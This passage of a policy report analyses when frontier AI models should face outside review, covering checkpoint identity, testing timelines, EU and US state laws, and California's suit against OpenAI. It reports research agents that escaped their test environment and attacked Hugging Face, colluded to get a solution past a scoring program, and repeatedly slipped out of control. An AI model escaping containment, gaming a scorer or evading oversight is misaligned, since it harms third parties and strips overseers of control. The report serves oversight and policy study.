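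Test scores also become less useful as triggers for review as models improve. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them. It now uses CoBench, in which a model looks for the causes of faults that Anthropic's engineers once solved. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations for the same budget. But staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so a developer that relied on the score alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

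### When a changed model counts as new

Reviewing every checkpoint would be impossible because a training run produces so many, but reviewing each product name only once would miss large changes made under the same name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, which is more than one review per name but fewer than one per checkpoint.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first checkpoint took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, but it could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". A newer checkpoint finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that big gains in capability do not always require a new model release.

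The results on the first range alone are weak evidence of a gain. If the two checkpoints were equally skilled, nine successes in twenty attempts would still split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The result on the second range makes a real difference more likely, because no model had finished that range before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found evidence of a difference in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cyber tests. It found that the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the long-term trend. The version that partners received in April was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: three to thirteen months). People who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the checkpoint whose scores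 they had seen.

Under a release trigger, these checkpoints would count as one model. A jump trigger could separate them, but only if the rule compared each checkpoint with the right earlier version. Suppose a gain of 10 points on some test requires a new review, and four successive checkpoints gain 4 points each. If the developer compares each checkpoint with the one before it, the score rises by 16 points without a review. If the developer compares each one with the last version outsiders reviewed, the third checkpoint triggers a review at 12 points.

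The measure must also be precise enough to detect the jump. On Anthropic's index, which combines many tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Opus 5 scored 160.73, but each estimate has a 95% confidence interval about ten points wide. A general index like this could detect a large jump but would be useless for deciding whether an ordinary successor counts as new.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, present the opposite problem. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas and is available only to vetted users. When Anthropic announced the pair, it had opened the looser biology settings to approved users and planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future". That step would give some people much more dangerous access without changing the weights, so neither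 compute nor a capability score would reflect it.

Fable and Mythos are the same model for a review of capabilities, and testers should use the version with fewer restrictions. Testing the public version can even measure the wrong model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the public version's predecessor, Fable 5, automatically passed certain high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who asked Fable 5 a dangerous biology question might therefore have graded an answer from Opus 4.8. In a review of safeguards, however, Fable and Mythos are different systems, and a good result for one is no evidence about the other.

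Whether a model is "the same" therefore depends on what the earlier review was meant to establish.

| Change since the review | Capabilities | Tendencies | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Compare quickly, retest if skills have grown | Retest | Retest refusals |
| Better harness or larger inference budget | Retest | Retest on long tasks | Retest |
| New filters, same weights | Earlier result stands | Earlier result stands | Retest |
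| New system prompt, same weights | Usually stands | Retest | Retest |
| Looser access for a new group | Earlier result stands | Earlier result stands | Retest for that group |
| New name only | Earlier result stands | Earlier result stands | Earlier result stands |

Retests need not all be equally deep. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching outsiders' access to the size of the change. For a minor update, testers might only send prompts and read answers. For a significant jump, they would also be able to fine-tune the model and get some access to its internal workings. Full access to its internals would suit a step-change in capability, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result. A developer could describe a step-change as a minor update, so someone else would have to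 check the size of the change.

### An unreleased model with published results

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 6 October, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. They cover 372 groups of results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The model was still not public on 29 November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a significant error. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof that a computer could check.

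A rule requiring review at release would not have applied during those twelve weeks, because publishing what a model writes does not give anyone outside the company use of the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, so a rule tied to a frozen release candidate might not have applied either.

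First internal use is harder to judge. OpenAI called the work that produced the manuscripts an evaluation, yet it yielded hundreds of results that the company considered worth publishing. Whether this same work counts depends on how internal use is defined. If it means practical work, a developer could call this testing and have no duty yet. If it includes any run that produces something of value, the duty had probably started by early September.

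A compute threshold may well have triggered a review during pre-training, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published the compute figure. A capability trigger would have applied if the rule required frequent testing and included a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI said in September that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If the skill appeared in that time, reviewers who tested every three months could have missed it.

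Outsiders reviewed some of the mathematics, but not the model. After OpenAI announced a result on another famous problem in October, five external physicists spent about two weeks checking that the formal proof matched the question (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). OpenAI also set up an independent mathematics advisory group, but said the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress (NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026)). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat OpenAI's claim that a single agent solved the problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A correct proof shows that the model can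 produce one, but not how often it fails, how much help it had or what else it can do.

A disclosure in December made it harder to argue that mathematics is harmless and that a review trigger would have been right to ignore this model. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government. They did not identify the models, so there may be no connection with the mathematics manuscripts. But finding a flaw in the mathematics of a cipher takes mathematical skill, and a leaked result could do damage even if the model stayed inside the company.

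### The timing conflict

A frozen release candidate avoids most of the difficulty over identity, because reviewers examine the same weights and safeguards that customers will get. But the later the developer freezes the model, the less time remains to do anything about the findings:

time left to act = time from freeze to release − length of the test

Suppose a thorough test takes 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer that freezes its model 25 business days before release has five days to respond to the results. If it freezes the model 10 days before, the test will still be running at launch. It could hand over a checkpoint 45 days before release and have 25 days to respond, but if it keeps training the model, customers will receive a version that nobody tested. Charnock and colleagues, who recommend longer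 access, acknowledge that the model may change so much during those 20 days that the test no longer applies to it.

Any repair makes the conflict worse. If reviewers find a serious flaw and the developer trains it away, the repaired model is a new version, and a second full test would add another four weeks. Developers under pressure from competitors have a reason to skip the second test.

In practice, outsiders have usually had much less than 20 business days. The table draws mainly on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked. It includes only cases with a published duration, so they may not be typical. The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's system card.

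| Model | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 business days |

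Testers had longer documented access to GPT-5 than to any other recent model on miclchen's list. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Even so, OpenAI had only six days between the first results and the launch, which is enough time to add a filter or delay the launch but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again.

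Short access also limits which questions testers can investigate. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed tests. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the model's release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the further experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time.

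Testers also didn't always have the version that customers later used. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, and AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final model may be stronger or weaker than the one tested, so reviewers can't correct for a mismatch by assuming that it is always a little stronger. The Mythos Preview checkpoint in AISI's first report was weaker at cyberattacks than the one partners received. But ARC Prize found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

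Better information can make up for some of the lost time. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which it called preliminary, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during its ten days of access. This lets outsiders reach a view quickly, but much of the evidence comes from the company under review.

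Developers can also split the testing in two. Outsiders run the longer tests on an earlier checkpoint, while there is still time to change the model, and then run a short comparison on the frozen candidate to check whether the results still hold. SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5 partly followed this approach, covering two pre-release checkpoints but within a single eight-day period.

The short comparison needs enough runs to detect a change. Ten attempts per checkpoint were too few to show on their own that a rise from three successes to six was real. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, so the second half of the test could use about 4 billion tokens for a single scenario.

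## Where do laws and government agreements draw the line?

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, despite its weaknesses, to decide which developers a law covers, and release to decide when a developer must publish its safety assessments. A few duties apply to models that nobody outside the company has used, such as notifying a regulator during training or reporting on the risks of internal use. But no law in force in the EU or the United States requires a developer to let outsiders examine a model before its own staff start working with it.

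### What counts as making a model available

The laws usually define narrower events rather than rely on the word "release". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that gives a checkpoint to METR for testing therefore hasn't deployed it, but giving the same checkpoint to a bank that wants to find flaws in its own software counts as deployment, even though the public has no access.

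The exception matters for cases like Claude Mythos Preview, which partners were using before Anthropic published its discussion of the risks. If the partners were mainly doing their own security work, and the model's training compute was above California's threshold, SB 53 required a report when the first partner gained access. If they were mainly evaluating the model, the report was not due yet. A developer can honestly describe many early partnerships either way.

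The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws the line at "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples such as offering the model as a download, through a programming interface, or in a chatbot built on it. A release limited to American companies would probably not place a model on the EU market, although it would count as deployment under California law.

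Officials sometimes use "release" much more loosely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement about 15 states' demands, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July 2026. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face escaped its test environment, but OpenAI never offered it to anyone, so OpenAI had not deployed it under California's definition.

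Publishing a model's work, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts, counts as neither deployment nor market placement.

### The EU's research exemption and its duty during training

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below that figure. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, developers should know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold.

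Take a planned run with 500 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 operations

The run passes the EU threshold after about 7% of its tokens and the 10^26 threshold in American state laws after about 67%. Because the training plan already shows that the run will pass the EU threshold, the EU's two-week notification period could end before training starts. The smaller run in the previous section, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would require notification in the EU but would fall outside the state laws.

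In the notification, the provider sends information showing that the model meets the condition, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider does not have to hand over a checkpoint or wait for permission to continue.

Even so, this duty seems to conflict with the Act's exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

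The provisions are consistent if the duty depends on what the developer intends to do with the model. A university that trains a model only to study how models learn has no obligations, however large the model is. A company that trains one to sell in the EU is also free to experiment without a regulator approving its methods, but it has to notify because it already expects to become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and count the provider's later development as part of the same cycle, both before and after the model is placed on the market.

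A developer's lawyers could read the Act more narrowly and argue that Article 2(8) excludes all development work, so no duty applies until the model reaches the market. At that point, the provider would have to assess risks from development as well as use, since Article 55 lists both. The main objection is that Article 52 would make little sense under this reading, because providers would have no reason to notify the Commission that a model is going to reach a threshold. The EU's courts have the final say, and the guidelines don't bind them.

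On either reading, a developer that does not intend to market a model has a good argument that the Act places no obligations on it. OpenAI did not intend to release the research models it was training in May 2026, so it could have claimed the exemption even while their agents were reaching the internet. The exception for real-world testing might not have removed that exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 comes closer to the definition because its internet access was deliberate.

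It's harder to tell whether the rules cover internal use. Recital 97 excludes a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the market by using it in internal processes that are essential to a product. A model that screens customers' requests for a commercial chatbot would probably qualify. It's less clear whether a model that helps design the next chatbot would, because no product depends on it yet.

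The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives more detail about the period before a model goes on the market. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. During development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. It carries out a full risk assessment, normally with independent external evaluators, before placing the model on the market, and it reports the results to the Commission's AI Office.

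Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This formally covers a research checkpoint intended for the market, but the company chooses the trigger points, runs the lighter tests and judges the risks itself, so outsiders may see nothing of the model until the full assessment.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

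### Internal use under California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". A company becomes one when it begins training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

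A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". The Act defines neither "internal use" nor "extensively", so each company can largely decide when its internal use is extensive enough to require a review.

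The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A company summarises only the assessments it has made, so the quality of this information depends on how seriously it follows its own framework.

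California's law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and how far third parties were involved, though the law doesn't require the developer to involve any. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's system, where developers report to regulators. The public therefore learns more under California's law once a model is available, but neither system gives the public much information about a model still in development.

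SB 53 has no exemption for research, so a research prototype above the compute threshold can be a frontier model. A company counts as a frontier developer from the start of a large enough training run, but the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the latest checkpoint has been trained with only 7.5 × 10^25. The company could argue that it does not yet have a frontier model, and that duties attached to such models, including incident reporting, begin only once the run passes the threshold.

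The Act's incident reporting requirement is narrow. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

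The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage near $1 billion, so whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 would depend largely on whether the agents' conduct counted as such deception. Their messages to one another may not have counted, since the agents were mostly trying to get a solution past a scoring program.

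The Act can also enforce commitments beyond its own requirements, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cyber risk, and that the group found no sign of them before deployment. OpenAI disputes the claim. If the framework had required the same safeguards before training or internal use, the Act would have made that commitment enforceable too. This gives companies a reason to keep such commitments vague.

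SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. These protections cover work on any of a frontier developer's foundation models, even one below the compute threshold. An employee could therefore tell the state about a research prototype long before a transparency report was due, but only if they recognised the danger and were willing to report it.

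### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of "deploy" and "frontier model", the same revenue threshold and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. As in California, large developers must report every three months on the risks of internal use, but in New York they need the state's agreement to follow a different schedule. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, while California allows 15 days.

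New York also requires a filing for development, which California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people, so the state learns nothing from it about what a model in training can do.

In New York, the Act exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, as well as the state's Empire AI research consortium. A company doing the same experiments gets no exemption. The Act's exemption therefore depends on who does the research, whereas the EU considers the purpose of the research and whether the model has reached the market.

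The first version of RAISE prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The amended text drops that prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million.

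Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). BillTrack50's bill summary lists the same main duties: a framework that covers internal use, a transparency report before deployment, and periodic summaries of risks from internal use.

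Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a safety audit of frontier models, but Latham & Watkins (2026) describe a compliance audit, which begins to apply in January 2028. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and may never test a model. Because the framework must cover internal use, an auditor could still examine how the company handles unreleased models, which no outsider has a right to do under the California or New York law.

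More models will come under these laws if the threshold stays the same. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it.

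### SB 1047 and duties before training

California's legislature had already passed a bill, SB 1047 in 2024, whose requirements would have started earlier. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, put cybersecurity protections in place, and build in the ability to shut the model down, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions.

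The developer would have had a second set of duties before it used the model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, or made it available to others. It would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. It could not have used or supplied a model that posed an unreasonable risk. For example, a company would have had to do this assessment before its staff used a new checkpoint to write production code, whereas SB 53 lets the company set the timing in its framework.

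The second set would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was evaluating them. The duties before training were more relevant because they covered security and shutdown from the start. But the shutdown mechanism that such a law requires can still fail, as OpenAI found in September 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider the risks of the setting where a system is used. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a less strict successor. SB 53 kept the compute threshold he had criticised but dropped the requirements that applied before training, so his objections do not fully explain the difference between the two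 bills.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its handling of unreleased models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during training and experiments, and that in the weeks before the July attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

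According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state believes there may be more incidents because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

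Neither of Bonta's two claims is based directly on SB 53. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That claim concerns both the unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and OpenAI's assurances that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community or a large number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

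Neither claim requires OpenAI to have deployed anything, sets a compute threshold, or exempts research. These old, general laws therefore fit the July attack better than SB 53, the new law written for AI. SB 53 may still matter, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

The allegation about removing safeguards is weaker than the one about the test environment. A court that treated removing safeguards as wrong in itself would discourage some of the most useful tests, which measure a model's full skill without refusals or filters. Weak isolation and failure to act on alerts are much harder to defend. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face days after the attack. In OpenAI's technical account, the company traced the attack to its models after an alert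 about its own systems, but this too was after the damage had been done.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

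The financial penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order would matter more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. That would regulate research prototypes directly, but only at OpenAI and only after an attack had already happened.

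A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups filed a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX that goes much further and seeks to pause further AI development altogether.

### Federal orders and voluntary testing

The federal government once required developers to report on training itself. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected the training and the model weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and had them include any training planned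 for the next six months.

The order's requirements did not depend on whether a model was released or used internally, and it did not exempt research prototypes. It gave nobody the right to test a model or stop a training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the proposed rule was final, so the government lost its earliest source of information about training.

Access starts much later under Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no compute threshold and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Because the access period is counted back from the release to partners, it never begins for a model that a developer only uses internally.

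For a model that goes to partners, a 30-day window would be long enough for the 20 business days in the EU's code. If the first partner to use Mythos Preview gained access before 26 March, a full 30-day window would have had to open before Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February. A rule tied to partner access can therefore bring a review forward to internal deployment, but only when a company gives partners access within a month of deploying the model internally.

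A framework followed in August but has not been published, so the public cannot check whether it defines more exactly which models are covered, when testing starts or what access testers get. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, already has voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones with its predecessor in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements leave the exact timing to negotiation, since "before" could mean an early checkpoint or the week before launch.

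On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor could look at training and internal use. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and an auditor who learns of a dangerous prototype would need the company's cooperation to act on it.

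### International commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", which is earlier than most of the laws require. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

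In the commitments, the companies make no exemption for research and recognise that the decision to train a model can be dangerous in itself. However, each company decides when an assessment during training is appropriate and sets its own thresholds. The companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, but did not promise outsiders access at any particular stage.

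Voluntary testing also leaves governments competing for the same few weeks. UK AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. The US government once asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI until US testing was complete, then reversed the request. If the request had stood, a 30-day US testing window followed by 20 business days in the UK would have taken about 58 days. Developers have rarely given outsiders even half that time, so UK AISI would often have received a model after its release or had to test an older checkpoint.

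### The instruments compared

The table includes the New York and Illinois laws, although they take effect only in January 2027.

| Instrument | Trigger | What the developer owes | Does internal use count? | Is research exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reaching 10^25 operations, or knowing the model will | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then risk assessment, security and incident reports | Yes, if essential to a product or service; otherwise unclear | Yes, if purely scientific or before market placement, except real-world testing |
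| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer's own trigger points, then market placement | Lighter tests during development, then a full assessment and a report to the AI Office | Yes, for models on their way to market | As in the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Starting a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations; every three months; deployment | Published framework; confidential summaries of internal risk; public transparency report | Yes, in the framework and summaries | No |
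| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus developing a model in the state | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Yes, in the framework and summaries | Only for New York universities and Empire AI |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly date | As in California, plus an independent audit from 2028 | Yes, in the framework and summaries | Follows California's template, which has no exemption |
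| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training; before use beyond training and evaluation | Security, shutdown ability and safety protocol; then a risk assessment and safeguards | Yes, once it went beyond training and evaluation | Training and evaluation were exempt from the later duties only |
| California unfair competition and nuisance law | Unlawful, unfair or misleading practices, or danger to the public | Whatever a court orders, including changes to testing | Yes, if it causes such harm | No |
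| 2023 US order (revoked) | Planned or ongoing training above 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and test results | Not a separate trigger | No |
| June 2026 US order (voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners | Government access for up to 30 days beforehand | No | In effect, until a partner release |
| August 2026 US framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
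| CAISI agreements of 2024 (voluntary) | A major new model, before and after public release | Access for government testers | Not a separate trigger | In effect, if no release is planned |
| September 2026 US accord (voluntary) | Not tied to a known stage of development | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Could fall under the controls | No known exemption |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company's own risk assessment and thresholds | Not a separate trigger | No |

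## How do developers decide that a model may move to the next stage?

The laws leave most decisions before release to the developers, so mainly the companies' own rules apply to an unfinished model. Many of these rules require a model to pass an internal assessment, or gate, before the company trains it further, lets staff use it or releases it. A gate works only if the test is due at a known time, the company has decided in advance what counts as failing, and somebody has the authority to stop the work.

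Twelve companies published such policies between September 2023 and December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for deployment, so their policies would not have required them to stop work on a dangerous research prototype.

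### Testing at fixed intervals

The early policies tied tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A later version extended the interval to six months. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's 2023 draft, which required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Testers would fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill, then test it with and without safeguards.

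*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that Anthropic's interval between tests, a fourfold increase in compute, might be too wide. In earlier research, in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt) had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. On a logarithmic scale, Anthropic's interval covers 86% of that increase (ln 4 / ln 5), and OpenAI's interval, a doubling, covers 43%. A skill that emerged over a threefold increase could appear completely between two of Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI would test at least once while it was emerging. OpenAI's shorter interval requires twice as many tests, six instead of three for a 64-fold increase in compute.

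Anthropic gave up this scheme in version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Version 3 relies instead on risk reports and published roadmaps of planned safety work. The reports can cover models that Anthropic never releases, but reporting a danger doesn't necessarily stop a model from moving to the next stage. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

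### What a failed test stops

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all provide for testing at more than one stage, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies differ more in what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Developer and policy | What a dangerous result stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
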